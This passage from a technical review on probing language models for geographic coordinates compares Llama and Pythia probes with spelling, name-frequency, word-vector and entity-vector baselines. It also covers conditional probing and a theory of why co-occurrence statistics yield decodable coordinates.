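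These figures probably overstate what spelling could do on Gurnee and Tegmark's list. The GeoNames data include names in many languages and scripts, and the script alone can narrow down the country. The data are also alternative names for places, and Adams and McKenzie do not mention keeping all of a place's names on the same side of the train-test split. The network may therefore have trained on one spelling of a town's name and been tested on another.

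Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran a spelling baseline on Gurnee and Tegmark's data, with the same rewritten names and the same split as the original study. The input was a count of every sequence of two to four characters in the name. Garg tried a ridge regression on these counts and two nonlinear methods on a compressed version of them, then used whichever did best on validation data. To check the set-up, Garg repeated the original Llama-2-7B probe for New York City and got an R² of 0.218, compared with the published 0.219.

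The table gives the spelling baseline's R² with its 95% confidence interval, next to the published scores for the linear probes.

| Places | Spelling | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | 0.22 | 0.36 |

For the world list, letter counts do at least as well as trained token embeddings, whose R² averages about 0.57 over the two coordinates, and static word vectors, whose R² is 0.50 to 0.59. The exact ranking is uncertain because Barenholtz used only linear probes and tested only places whose names GloVe covers. Still, there is no sign that averaging a large model's token embeddings predicts location better than counting letters. Letter sequences have the advantage that they can cross token boundaries and far outnumber the 4,096 values in a Llama embedding.

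Garg expresses the model's lead as a share of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained:

share = (R² of the model − R² of spelling) / (1 − R² of spelling)

For Llama-2-7B on the world list, this share is (0.881 − 0.61) / 0.39, or about 70%. For Llama-2-70B it is 77%. On the United States list, the two models reach 63% and 75%. These shares are approximate. A better method for reading the spelling would raise the baseline and lower the shares. But dividing by 1 − R² assumes that perfect prediction is possible, and if it isn't, the true shares are higher.

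Llama computes its activations from the place name, so they cannot contain more information about the location than the name does. In principle, "Timbuktu" is enough to identify one city, but using the name to locate the city requires having learned where Timbuktu is. The spelling baseline can learn about locations only from the roughly 31,700 training places, whereas a probe on Llama's activations can also use what Llama learned from 2 trillion tokens of text. The gap of 0.27 is therefore good evidence that Llama learned where places are from text, but it does not show what form that knowledge takes.

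For New York City, however, the 70-billion-parameter model's score lies within the baseline's confidence interval, and the smaller model's score lies below it. Garg attributes the strong baseline to borough names and numbers. Numbers can be very informative in Manhattan, for example, where the numbered streets run in order from south to north. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model had its biggest relative advantage on this list, and suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. The largest model may instead just be making better use of clues in the names. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole borough out of the probe's training set, the model's proximity error on that borough was 0.433, not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

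Activations that score below the spelling baseline may still contain location information that the letter counts lack, since the low score could come from omitting some of the clues in the letters. A regression on both the letter counts and the activations would test this. If it predicted the locations of new places better than a regression on the letter counts alone, the activations would contain such information.

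### How often a name occurs

Name frequency could help predict where a place is, and it could also affect how accurately a model learns the place's location. A correlation between frequency and probe error is evidence only about the second possibility.

Frequency is a severely limited predictor of location because it is a single number. A regression on frequency alone would put Toronto and Sydney at the same point if their names were equally common, and all its predictions would lie on a single curve across the map. Even a clear regional difference in frequency would produce a low R². If the standard deviation of latitude were 25 degrees and the more common half of the names were on average 10 degrees further north than the other half, knowing which half a name belonged to would explain 5²/25², or 4%, of the variance in latitude.

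Name frequency predicts attributes that measure size better than it predicts latitude and longitude. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of the open model OLMo-2-13B. The logarithm of the count had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the country's area, so a model could often tell which of two countries is larger by choosing the one with more mentions. Coordinates have no such obvious link to how much people write about a place.

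*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* comes closest to a direct test. It counted country names in a sample of the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. Countries named more often tended to be further north, but the p-value was 0.06, and there was no correlation with longitude. For 200 to 300 countries, that p-value implies a correlation of about 0.11 to 0.13, which would explain less than 2% of the variance in latitude.

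A rare place name on the world list might suggest a country that English Wikipedia covers well. Many minor railway stations in Britain had enough page views to get onto the list, while in a thinly covered country perhaps only the best-known places did.

There is better evidence that frequency affects accuracy. In the same study, probes on most Pythia models had smaller errors for places in countries mentioned more often, although the correlation was mild, and it was not significant for the smallest model. A place's population did not correlate with the error. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) suggests a possible reason. It found that models form coherent linear representations of a relation, such as which country a landmark is in, when the two terms occur together often enough in the training text. A linear probe might therefore fail on a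 place that the text rarely mentions alongside its country.

Counts of country names leave another explanation open. Countries with many mentions, such as the United States, also tend to have many places on the list, so the probe has more nearby examples to learn from. Its errors could be smaller there even if the model knew all countries equally well. Counts for individual places would help separate these effects, but they are hard to get. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* avoided them because many names are ambiguous. For example, searching for the Swiss town of Fully would mostly find the English word "fully".

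A frequency-only baseline would still be fairly easy to run. Links to a place's Wikipedia article would give a count that does not confuse the town with the word, and Gurnee and Tegmark already collected page views. With fᵢ as the count for place i, the baseline would be

latitudeᵢ = g(log fᵢ) and longitudeᵢ = h(log fᵢ)

Here g and h are smooth curves fitted to the training places, and R² on the usual test places would show how much location information frequency carries. A second regression could examine the probe's errors:

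log dᵢ = β log fᵢ + γ log(1 + nᵢ) + c + uᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true points, nᵢ is the number of training places within a few hundred kilometres, c is a constant for each country, and uᵢ is the unexplained remainder. A negative β would mean that, within a country and with equally many training places nearby, the probe locates common names more accurately than rare ones. To show that frequency causes the difference, an experiment would have to change how often places occur in the training text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* manipulates frequency in this way to study how models learn to compare entities, and the same approach could work for coordinates.

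## Word co-occurrence and static vectors

A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that reflects which words tend to appear near a given word. The vector for "Bergen" can therefore capture the city's association with fjords, ferries and the North Sea, which theSpelling and frequency of its name do not. On the places that Gurnee and Tegmark collected, averages of these vectors explain 50% to 59% of the variance in coordinates, compared with 88% for Llama-2-7B's activations. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles explain 79%, but their typical error in kilometres is about three times that of Llama's activations.

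### From counts to vectors

Static vectors start from counts of which words occur near which. Let Xᵢⱼ be the number of times word j occurs within a few words of word i in a large body of text. GloVe gives every word i a vector wᵢ and every neighbouring word j a vector cⱼ, and adjusts them so that, across the pairs that occur together,

wᵢ·cⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

The constants aᵢ and bⱼ account for how common the two words are, so the product wᵢ·cⱼ reflects how strongly they are associated.

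Suppose that "fjord" occurs 80 times near "Bergen", 60 times near "Tromsø" and once near "Mumbai", while "monsoon" occurs once near each of the Norwegian cities and 90 times near "Mumbai". The logarithms of these counts are 4.4, 4.1 and 0 for "fjord" and 0, 0 and 4.5 for "monsoon". To fit them, the vectors for Bergen and Tromsø must have similar dot products with the vector for "fjord" and similar dot products with the vector for "monsoon". The same is true for thousands of other neighbouring words, so the two vectors end up close together even if no sentence mentions both cities. A regression trained on Bergen's coordinates can then give a reasonable estimate of Tromsø's.

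The version of GloVe that Barenholtz used has a vocabulary of 400,000 words. A full table of co-occurrence counts for that vocabulary would have 160 billion cells, while the word vectors, at 300 numbers each, contain 120 million numbers. The vectors therefore cannot reproduce every count, and they capture mainly the patterns that many words share. Word2Vec trains a small network to predict the words near each word and keeps the network's weights as the vectors, without building the table. fastText is a later extension of Word2Vec.

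The average of a name's word vectors ignores word order, so researchers call this kind of input a bag of words. The average also gives "County" as much weight as "Dallas" and leaves out any word not in the vocabulary. Word2Vec has separate vectors for some phrases, such as "New York", but replacing them with averages of single-word vectors changed R² by at most 0.01.

How names are split into words may matter more. Barenholtz's procedure keeps apostrophes inside words, so it would look up "Iowa's" as a single word in "Iowa's Dallas County". If the vocabulary contains only "Iowa", the procedure skips the most useful word and gives the probe the average of the vectors for "Dallas" and "County". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote about a quarter of their names in this form, so more careful splitting might raise the word vectors' scores.

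Researchers found geography in word counts before large language models existed. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) applied latent semantic analysis, an older way of compressing word counts, to newspaper text to rate the similarity of the 50 largest cities in the United States. When the cities were arranged with similar ones close together, their positions correlated with their true latitudes and longitudes. Simple co-occurrence counts gave the same result. But the arrangement had no compass directions, so it matched a map with north and south reversed as well as it matched the real one, as *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015) instead trained a regression from word vectors to known attributes of countries and cities, including coordinates, and cut the error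 of a simple baseline by 30%. Barenholtz also cites Konkol and colleagues' *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (2017) for predicting such attributes from Word2Vec.

### Word2Vec and the early language models

Liétard and colleagues compared Word2Vec with five language models on their 3,527 cities, each with at least 100,000 people. For the language models, they put each city's name into three short sentences, such as "She moved to X", and averaged each model's last four layers over the tokens of the name. They used the Word2Vec vectors without a sentence. The linear probe was a lasso regression, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, and the nonlinear probe was a network with 100 hidden units.

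The table gives the error reduction relative to permuted coordinates, with the average error in brackets.

| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.498 (3,447 km) | 0.666 (2,612 km) |
| BERT | 0.454 (3,780 km) | 0.479 (4,195 km) |
| BERT-large | 0.555 (3,077 km) | 0.585 (3,315 km) |
| GPT-2 | 0.364 (4,498 km) | 0.424 (4,613 km) |
| RoBERTa | 0.398 (4,148 km) | 0.466 (4,278 km) |
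| RoBERTa-large | 0.466 (3,686 km) | 0.517 (3,876 km) |

Word2Vec beat every language model except BERT-large with the linear probe, and beat all of them with the nonlinear probe. Barenholtz says the study found the language models no better than Word2Vec, which matches the study's overall conclusion but leaves out BERT-large's lead with the linear probe.

The two columns of error reductions are hard to compare because each probe is measured against its own error on permuted coordinates. The nonlinear probe gave every model a larger error reduction, but it lowered the error in kilometres only for Word2Vec and raised it for all five language models. BERT-large's average error rose from 3,077 to 3,315 kilometres. Its error reduction still went up because the error on permuted coordinates rose even more, from 6,911 to 7,997 kilometres. Using the better probe for each model, Word2Vec's average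 error is 15% smaller than BERT-large's.

The linear probe may also have put Word2Vec at a disadvantage. Liétard and colleagues used a fixed lasso penalty rather than tuning it for each model. A fixed penalty constrains the probe more when the vectors have small values, because the probe then needs larger weights to make the same predictions. If Word2Vec's values are smaller than BERT's and were not rescaled, the penalty would have lowered its linear score, which could explain why its score rose so much with the nonlinear probe.

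Word2Vec, a simple method, did about as well as BERT, a small network, but it was trained on about thirty times as much text. Its training text came from Google News and contained at least 100 billion words, whereas BERT's contained about 3.3 billion. The result therefore provides little evidence about how Word2Vec would compare with a network trained on more text than it was, such as Llama 2.

Liétard and colleagues also measured how similar the vectors of different cities were. In Word2Vec, two cities in the same country had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.24 for cities in different countries, so the grouping by country is visible without a regression. For GPT-2 the figures were 0.90 and 0.89. Almost any two GPT-2 vectors point in similar directions, so they could still contain information about countries in small differences that a regression can use but a raw similarity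 score hides.

### Word vectors on the world list

Barenholtz ran the comparison that Gurnee and Tegmark had left out, using their list of world places, their train-test split, and a similar linear ridge probe. All three sets of word vectors have 300 numbers per word.

| Input | Training text | Names covered | Latitude R² | Longitude R² | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news | 85% | 0.469 | 0.526 | 0.497 |
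| Word2Vec | About 100 billion tokens of news | 88% | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.560 |
| fastText | Wikipedia and news | 92% | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion tokens | 100% | – | – | 0.881 |

Llama's figure is the one that Gurnee and Tegmark published. It exceeds fastText's by 0.29 and GloVe's by 0.38.

Each score covers only the places whose names contain at least one word in the vocabulary. If a probe predicted the mean coordinates for all the remaining places, it would explain almost none of their variance. The scores for the full list would then fall to roughly 0.42 for GloVe, 0.49 for Word2Vec and 0.54 for fastText, assuming both groups of places are equally scattered. This scoring is harsh on word vectors, but a probe on Llama's activations has to make a prediction for every name.

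Some of the word vectors' accuracy may not come from co-occurrence. As with random token embeddings, a probe could exploit recurring words such as "County" even if every word had an arbitrary vector. Since letter counts reached 0.61 on this list, fastText's score of 0.59 is not enough to show that co-occurrence carries geographic information. Repeating the experiment with a random 300-dimensional vector for each word would show how much co-occurrence adds.

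Liétard and colleagues' city data are better evidence on this point because many large cities have one-word names that no other city on the list shares. A probe on Word2Vec therefore has few recurring words to use and must rely on similarities between the vectors of different words.

### Which words matter

Barenholtz also tested which kinds of association the probe uses. For each category of words, such as country names, he found up to 20 main directions along which the words' 300-dimensional GloVe vectors vary. He then removed those directions from every place's vector and trained a new probe. For comparison, he did the same with 200 sets of random words, matched to the category in number, frequency, capitalization and vector length.

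The table shows how much R² fell and, in brackets, the average fall for the random words. Before any removal, R² was 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

| Directions removed | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 (0.032) | 0.091 (0.055) |
| Regions and continents | 0.053 (0.022) | 0.037 (0.032) |
| Climate and weather | 0.019 (0.008) | 0.004 (0.008) |
| Cardinal directions | 0.013 (0.007) | 0.005 (0.013) |
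| Culture and language | 0.019 (0.020) | 0.017 (0.029) |
| Economic terms | 0.008 (0.008) | 0.006 (0.009) |

Country names were the only category that mattered significantly for longitude. For latitude, regions and climate mattered too, which makes sense because climate varies much more from north to south than from east to west. Words for the cardinal directions made no significant difference for either coordinate, so the probe does not seem to depend on text that calls places northern or eastern.

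Even removing the country-name directions caused only a small drop in accuracy, which suggests that the information is spread over many words. Associations with countries may still be important, because a vector without the directions for "Norway" and "Sweden" can still reflect associations with "Norwegian", "Oslo" and "fjord", and the new probe can use them.

The March 2026 version of the paper, which relied partly on a set of 272 cities, gave a different impression. For those cities, word vectors predicted latitude with an R² of 0.71. Removing the directions for all six categories, 105 of the 300 dimensions, reduced this to 0.27, whereas removing 105 random dimensions lowered it by only 0.05. Barenholtz concluded that country names, climate vocabulary and regional terms carried most of the geographic information. He also suggested that longitude depends more on which city names occur together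 than on descriptive words. Temperature, by contrast, was associated with recognizable words, such as "dengue" and "tropical" for hot places and "skiing" for cold ones.

The October 2026 revision dropped the analysis of the 272 cities. With 300 numbers per city, an unpenalized regression could fit 272 cities perfectly wherever they were, so the results depended heavily on the penalty and on the choice of cities. The paper had already warned that selecting cities by vocabulary might favor easy cases. The revision also states that all of its probes fit a constant, which implies that some earlier ones did not. Without a constant, a probe has to produce the average latitude from the vectors, so removing dimensions can damage that average as well as the geographic differences.

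The newer test covers 33,500 places and uses a stricter comparison, because removing random words discards more useful information than removing random directions. But it removes only one category at a time, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that removing all six together does much more damage.

### Vectors for identified places

Places that share a name can have different entity vectors, whereas averaging word vectors gives them the same one. Barenholtz matched the places to Wikipedia articles by name and found Wikipedia2Vec vectors for 89% of the places. The table compares probes on these vectors with probes on the two language models, all tested on the same 5,984 places.

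| Input | R², latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

On almost the same places, averaged fastText vectors scored 0.59 and 0.62, so entity vectors close about two-thirds of the gap between fastText and Llama. Each entity vector belongs to an article rather than a string of words, so two counties do not get similar vectors just because both names contain "County". Entity vectors' R² of 0.79 is well above the 0.61 for spelling, though they were tested on a slightly easier set of places. Fixed associations can therefore carry substantial geographic information.

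Barenholtz says that entity vectors match Pythia at predicting coordinates. They match it on R², but their median error is twice Pythia's. The two measures can differ in this way because R² depends on squared errors.

Two latitude probes can have the same R² but different median errors. For example, the latitudes of ten towns might have a total squared deviation of 5,000 from their mean. If one probe misses every town by 10 degrees, its squared errors add up to 10 × 10² = 1,000, so its R² is 1 − 1,000/5,000 = 0.80. If another probe misses nine towns by 5 degrees and the last by 27.8 degrees, its squared errors add up to 9 × 5² + 27.8², which is also about 1,000, so its R² is also 0.80. The median error is 10 degrees (about 1,110 kilometres) for the first probe and 5 degrees (about 555 kilometres) for the second.

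Pythia's errors must be distributed more like those of the second probe. Pythia locates most places fairly well, but a smaller number of very large errors lowers its R² to the level of the entity vectors. Some of these errors may occur because the model is given only the name and its activation reflects another place with that name. Entity vectors avoid this mistake because Barenholtz attached them to articles beforehand, but they locate the typical place less precisely. Comparing the errors on ambiguous and unambiguous names would test this explanation.

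Entity vectors match Pythia in how much of the worldwide variation in location a probe can recover. But probes on Pythia place a typical town far more precisely, and Llama's median error is less than a third of the entity vectors'.

### Unequal conditions

The comparison favors entity vectors in some ways, because each vector represents an already identified place and the vectors are trained on links between articles as well as on nearby words. An article about a village usually links to its district and country, which gives more explicit geographic information than most text does. Training the vectors on nearby words alone would show how much the links contribute.

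Like the entity vectors, Pythia shares a source with the list of places, because its training text, the Pile, includes English Wikipedia as a small part of a much larger collection. Barenholtz treats the result as an existence proof that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance once the place has been identified. That claim is reasonable and doesn't require the entity vectors and Pythia to have equal resources.

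Other differences favor the language models. Llama was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as Word2Vec and more than 300 times as many as GloVe. The best way to remove this difference would be to train static vectors on the Pile and compare them with Pythia, which was trained on the same text. Any remaining gap would have to come from how each method processes the text or from the size of its vectors.

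Llama's activations are also much longer than the word vectors, but this explains very little of its lead. Reducing them to 300 principal components, the combinations of numbers that vary most across the training places, lowered R² by no more than 0.02. The test does not show how well static vectors would do with 4,096 numbers, since a longer vector can preserve more of the original co-occurrence counts. It also does not show the effect of restricting what a model can store while it learns, because Llama's activations were compressed after training.

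Restricting the comparison to places with entity vectors makes the task easier for every probe. Barenholtz trained probes on all training places and scored them separately on test places with and without an entity vector.

| Input | With entity vector | Without entity vector |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.28 |
| fastText | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.34 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.57 |
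| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.71 |

He argues that the drops are similar enough for comparisons on the easier, covered places to be fair. This holds for latitude, where Llama's lead over fastText is 0.30 on covered places and 0.27 on uncovered ones. For longitude, the lead grows from 0.28 to 0.37, so the language models seem to do better on places that word vectors handle badly, although the test set has only 695 uncovered places.

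We can't run an equivalent check on the entity vectors, because the harder places don't have any. If a probe predicted the mean for all of these places, the overall R² for entity vectors would fall from 0.79 to about 0.71, again assuming that the missing places are as scattered as the others. Pythia would then be ahead on R² too.

### What one representation adds to another

Subtracting a baseline's R² from a model's does not show whether the two inputs contain the same information. A model and a baseline could both score 0.6 while each captured something the other missed.

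Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a method that deals with this problem. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the model's activations joined together. The difference between the two scores measures what the activations add. If B is the baseline, H the activations and [B; H] the two joined end to end, then

conditional gain = score of [B; H] − score of B

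Parts of speech illustrate the need for conditional probing. Suppose a model's activations identify a word's part of speech only when it differs from the usual one. A probe on these activations alone would score worse than a probe on a simple word vector, because most words have their usual part of speech most of the time. Subtracting the word vector's score from the activations' score would therefore give a negative result, whereas conditional probing would give a positive one because the activations supply information the word vector lacks.

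Conditional probing narrowed the gap between ELMo's two layers, where Hewitt and Liang had suspected that word identity was affecting the scores. Subtracting the word embeddings' score from each layer's score gave the first layer 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech beyond the embeddings, and the second 0.16. Conditional probing raised these to 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent disadvantage came from losing information that was already in the embeddings.

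For a regression scored by squared error, Garg shows that the conditional gain is simply a difference in R². Joining the activations to the baseline reduces the average squared error from MSE(B) to MSE(B, H), and dividing this reduction by the variance of the target gives

(MSE(B) − MSE(B, H)) / variance = R²(B, H) − R²(B)

Barenholtz reports a joint probe of this kind, but uses it to answer the opposite question. He measures how much static word vectors add to the activations, R²(B, H) − R²(H). Adding the vectors raised R² by at most 0.01 across places and historical figures. For the coordinates of places, R² did not change at two decimals, staying at 0.76 and 0.79 for Pythia and at 0.88 for both coordinates for Llama. A linear probe can therefore get little or nothing useful from the word vectors that it cannot already get from the activations.

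The same joint scores also show how much the activations add to the word vectors, which is the comparison Hewitt and colleagues intended. GloVe alone scores 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Adding Llama's activations raises both scores to 0.88, so the activations contribute 0.41 and 0.35. Pythia's activations contribute 0.29 and 0.26. Subtracting GloVe's score from the model's own score gives the same figures, because the activations already include whatever was useful in the word vectors. Subtracting a word-vector baseline is therefore safe on this list.

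A contribution as small as 0.01 from the word vectors is to be expected whether Llama learned richer associations from more text or learned a map, since either would make crude associations redundant. The 0.01 is therefore not evidence that Llama contains only word associations.

Entity vectors are a more interesting case for a joint probe because they tie with Pythia on R² but make different kinds of error, so the two inputs may well complement each other. If adding entity vectors to Pythia's activations raised R² from, say, 0.79 to 0.87, the vectors would hold information that a linear probe cannot find in Pythia. If R² stayed at 0.79, Pythia's activations would already contain everything useful in the entity vectors, and the difference in median error would have to come from what Pythia adds.

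A joint probe can also combine several baselines. Letter counts and word vectors each explain around 60% of the variance. Together they would probably explain more, because letter sequences can indicate a name's language, while word vectors can relate names that share no letters. The activations would then add less to the combined baseline than to either one alone.

Conditional gains are harder to compare across datasets. Garg demonstrates this with a small model trained on a statistical task, in which the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the test data changed. The new data contained less information about the answer, so the largest gain available to a linear probe also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model captured about 95% of the available gain in both cases, although the drop made its representation seem much worse. Similarly, a smaller gain on a list of obscure villages than on a list of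 capitals could reflect how little the villages' names reveal rather than a failure of the model.

### Later models

The largest model in Barenholtz's own experiments is Llama-2-7B, and there seems to be no published comparison with static vectors on the same places for any model released after Llama 2. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, does include coordinate probes on newer models. For Qwen3-1.7B, one of its smaller models, it reports an R² of 0.62 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude on held-out cities.

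That latitude score is lower than the 0.71 that word vectors reached on the 272 cities in Barenholtz's March version, but the comparison means little because the two studies used different cities. A list of famous cities can be much easier for word vectors than a list that includes minor railway stations. Testing whether Qwen3-1.7B has an advantage over static vectors would require running both on the same cities with the same split.

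*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) trains newer models, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, to write descriptions of locations, then uses a small nonlinear network to predict coordinates from five of their layers. Every trained version gave smaller errors than the same model without this training. The paper also argues that if geographic knowledge depended only on co-occurrence between descriptions and coordinates, coordinates should be easiest to decode from the versions that saw the exact coordinates beside each description during training. The study provides evidence about what a model learns from additional training on locations, but it does not show how much better an ordinary model's activations predict coordinates than static vectors do.

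The static vectors' scores on Gurnee and Tegmark's list do not depend on the language model, so 0.59 for fastText and 0.79 for entity vectors still serve as baselines for newer models. To complete the missing experiment, researchers only need to run the names through a newer open model and fit the same probe. They should report the median error as well as R².

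## Why co-occurrence statistics yield decodable coordinates

A linear probe can recover coordinates from static word vectors, even though these vectors are built only from counts of neighbouring words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. If text mentions nearby places together more often than distant ones, the vectors of places vary mainly in long waves across the map, and a probe can add these waves together to get latitude and longitude.

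### The co-occurrence matrix

The theory starts with a table that has one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary. Let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the frequencies of words i and j, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words in the text consists of i and j. If words occurred independently of each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Each cell of the table measures how far the real text departs from this:

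M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

A value of 0 means the two words occur together as often as expected by chance. Words that occur together twice as often as that get 1/1.5, or 0.67. Values range from −2, for words that never occur together, to 2. For moderate values, M* is almost the same as the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ. Dividing by the frequencies keeps common names such as "London" from seeming close to everything.

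Word vectors are a compressed version of this table, and its eigenvectors determine what the compression keeps. An eigenvector is a pattern φ that gives every word a number. If we replace each word's number with the sum of all the words' numbers, weighted by that word's row of M*, we get the same pattern back, multiplied by a constant λ, the eigenvalue. Together the patterns rebuild the table:

M*ᵢⱼ = λ₁φ₁(i)φ₁(j) + λ₂φ₂(i)φ₂(j) + …

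The patterns with the largest eigenvalues contribute most to this sum. If each word's vector has only 300 numbers, keeping the 300 leading patterns gives the closest approximation to M*, and the k-th number in word i's vector is √λₖ φₖ(i).

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) showed in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* that Word2Vec approximately learns these patterns. They simplified its training objective and the weights it gives to word pairs, then derived that training learns the leading eigenvectors one at a time, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. Vectors computed directly from M* for 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia solved 66.3% of a standard set of analogies, such as "France is to Paris as Japan is to Tokyo". Ordinary Word2Vec solved 68.0%, and vectors computed from the plain logarithms solved 8.4%. The study did not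 test GloVe, which has a different training objective.

### From distance to waves

The central assumption is that how often two places occur together, relative to their frequencies, depends only on the distance between them:

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ × C̃(distance between i and j)

Two Norwegian towns 100 kilometres apart should therefore have the same M* as two Indian towns 100 kilometres apart. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both places by the same amount leaves the value unchanged.

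For example, suppose that towns are evenly spaced in a long row, and that M* is 1 for a town with itself, ½ for towns one step apart, ¼ for towns two steps apart, and so on. Multiplying a pattern by M* then gives each town its own number plus half the number of each neighbour, a quarter of the number of each town two steps away, and so on.

If the pattern alternates between +1 and −1, the neighbours cancel most of each town's own value. A town at +1 ends up with 1 + 2(−½ + ¼ − ⅛ + …) = ⅓, and a town at −1 ends up with −⅓. The pattern keeps its shape but shrinks to a third of its size, so its eigenvalue is ⅓. In a slowly changing pattern, a town's neighbours have nearly the same value as the town, so they reinforce it.

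Any regular wave keeps its shape in this way. Number the towns along the row, let town n have the value cos(θn), and take the two towns that lie a steps to either side of it. Their values add up to

cos(θ(n + a)) + cos(θ(n − a)) = 2 cos(θa) cos(θn)

This is the town's own value times a factor that is the same for every town in the row. That factor is the wave's eigenvalue, C(0) + 2C(1)cos(θ) + 2C(2)cos(2θ) + …, where C(a) is the value of M* at a distance of a steps. The table gives the result for the row of towns.

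| Wave repeats every | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 2 towns | 0.33 |
| 4 towns | 0.60 |
| 6 towns | 1.00 |
| 12 towns | 1.95 |
| 24 towns | 2.64 |

The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so they become the leading components of the towns' vectors. The order of the towns came entirely from association fading with distance, since the calculation used no coordinates.

A real row of towns has ends, where the cancellation is incomplete. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for associations that fall exponentially with distance. The components are still sine and cosine waves, with slightly adjusted wavelengths, and the first one rises along most of the row, so it is already close to being a coordinate. By their formula, if association falls to about 37% of its starting value over half the length of the row, the first component alone explains about 95% of the variance in the towns' positions.

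### How a probe adds up the waves

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the components, so it can use further waves to correct the first one. Mathematicians have long known how to write a straight line as a sum of waves. For a position x between −1 and 1, the Fourier series is

x = (2/π) × (sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …)

The waves' coefficients, once rescaled for the size of each component, are the weights a probe would need. One wave leaves 39% of the variance in position unexplained, three leave 17%, and ten leave 6%. For a large number of waves m, the unexplained share is roughly 0.61/m.

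A map needs many more components than a row because waves can run in every direction. The number of different waves that fit up to m times across a square map is roughly πm², the area of a circle of radius m. Only waves that run exactly north–south help with latitude, and only those that run exactly east–west help with longitude. Diagonal waves help with neither, but they still take up components because their eigenvalues are of similar size.

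Karkada and colleagues prove that with r components in D dimensions, the unexplained share shrinks at least as fast as r to the power −1/D when r is large. For a map, D is 2, and with many places the bound is

unexplained share ≤ (6/π²) / (√(r/π) − 1/√2)

With 314 components, at most 6.5% of the variance remains unexplained. Halving that bound to about 3.2% takes 1,257 components, four times as many. Unexplained variance measures squared error, so halving the typical error in kilometres means dividing the unexplained share by four, which takes about 16 times as many components.

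The proof assumes a regular grid that wraps around, so the right edge of the map joins the left. Position then jumps from 1 to −1 at the edge. Smooth waves reproduce a jump poorly, so the first wave explains only 61% of the variance here, compared with 95% in the example of a row with ends. A real region doesn't wrap around, so it may need fewer components than the bound suggests. However, word vectors also have to represent grammar, topics and much else, so only some of their components are available for geography.

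The researchers checked the rate on years instead of places. They fitted an unpenalized regression to the word vectors of 60 randomly chosen years from 1900 to 2020, tested it on the remaining years, and repeated this 100 times. As they added components, training error fell at about the predicted rate, but test error rose sharply when the number of components reached the number of training years. This peak is the usual result of overfitting, and a ridge penalty removed it. The theorem describes how well a probe can fit a set of places. The probe's accuracy on new places also depends on the number of training examples.

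### Does text follow the assumption?

Karkada and colleagues measured the symmetry directly for months and years. On Wikipedia, the M* of two months depends mostly on the interval between them and falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. The same is true of years, although the two world wars distort the pattern because so many articles discuss them. They report no such curve for places, but geographers have studied the question for other reasons.

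Hu, Ye and Shaw (2017), in *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles*, counted how often articles in the Guardian mentioned pairs of the 100 largest cities in the contiguous United States. They fitted a gravity model, in which the number of joint mentions is proportional to

cᵢcⱼ / d^β

Here cᵢ and cⱼ are the numbers of articles that mention each city, d is the distance between them, and β measures how quickly joint mentions fall with distance. This is the symmetry assumption with a particular choice of C̃. The best fit had a β of 0.23 and explained 65% of the variance in the logarithm of joint mentions, though the cities' overall frequencies account for part of that.

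At a β of 0.23, distance has a weak effect. Doubling the distance between two cities lowers their joint mentions by 15%, which changes M* by about 0.16 on its scale from −2 to 2. The effect varies by topic. Doubling the distance lowers joint mentions by 34% in news about disasters, 5% in sport and 2% in human-interest stories. These figures may understate the effect for two reasons. Hu and colleagues left out pairs of cities that never appeared together. They also counted mentions anywhere in an article, whereas word vectors usually depend on words a few places apart.

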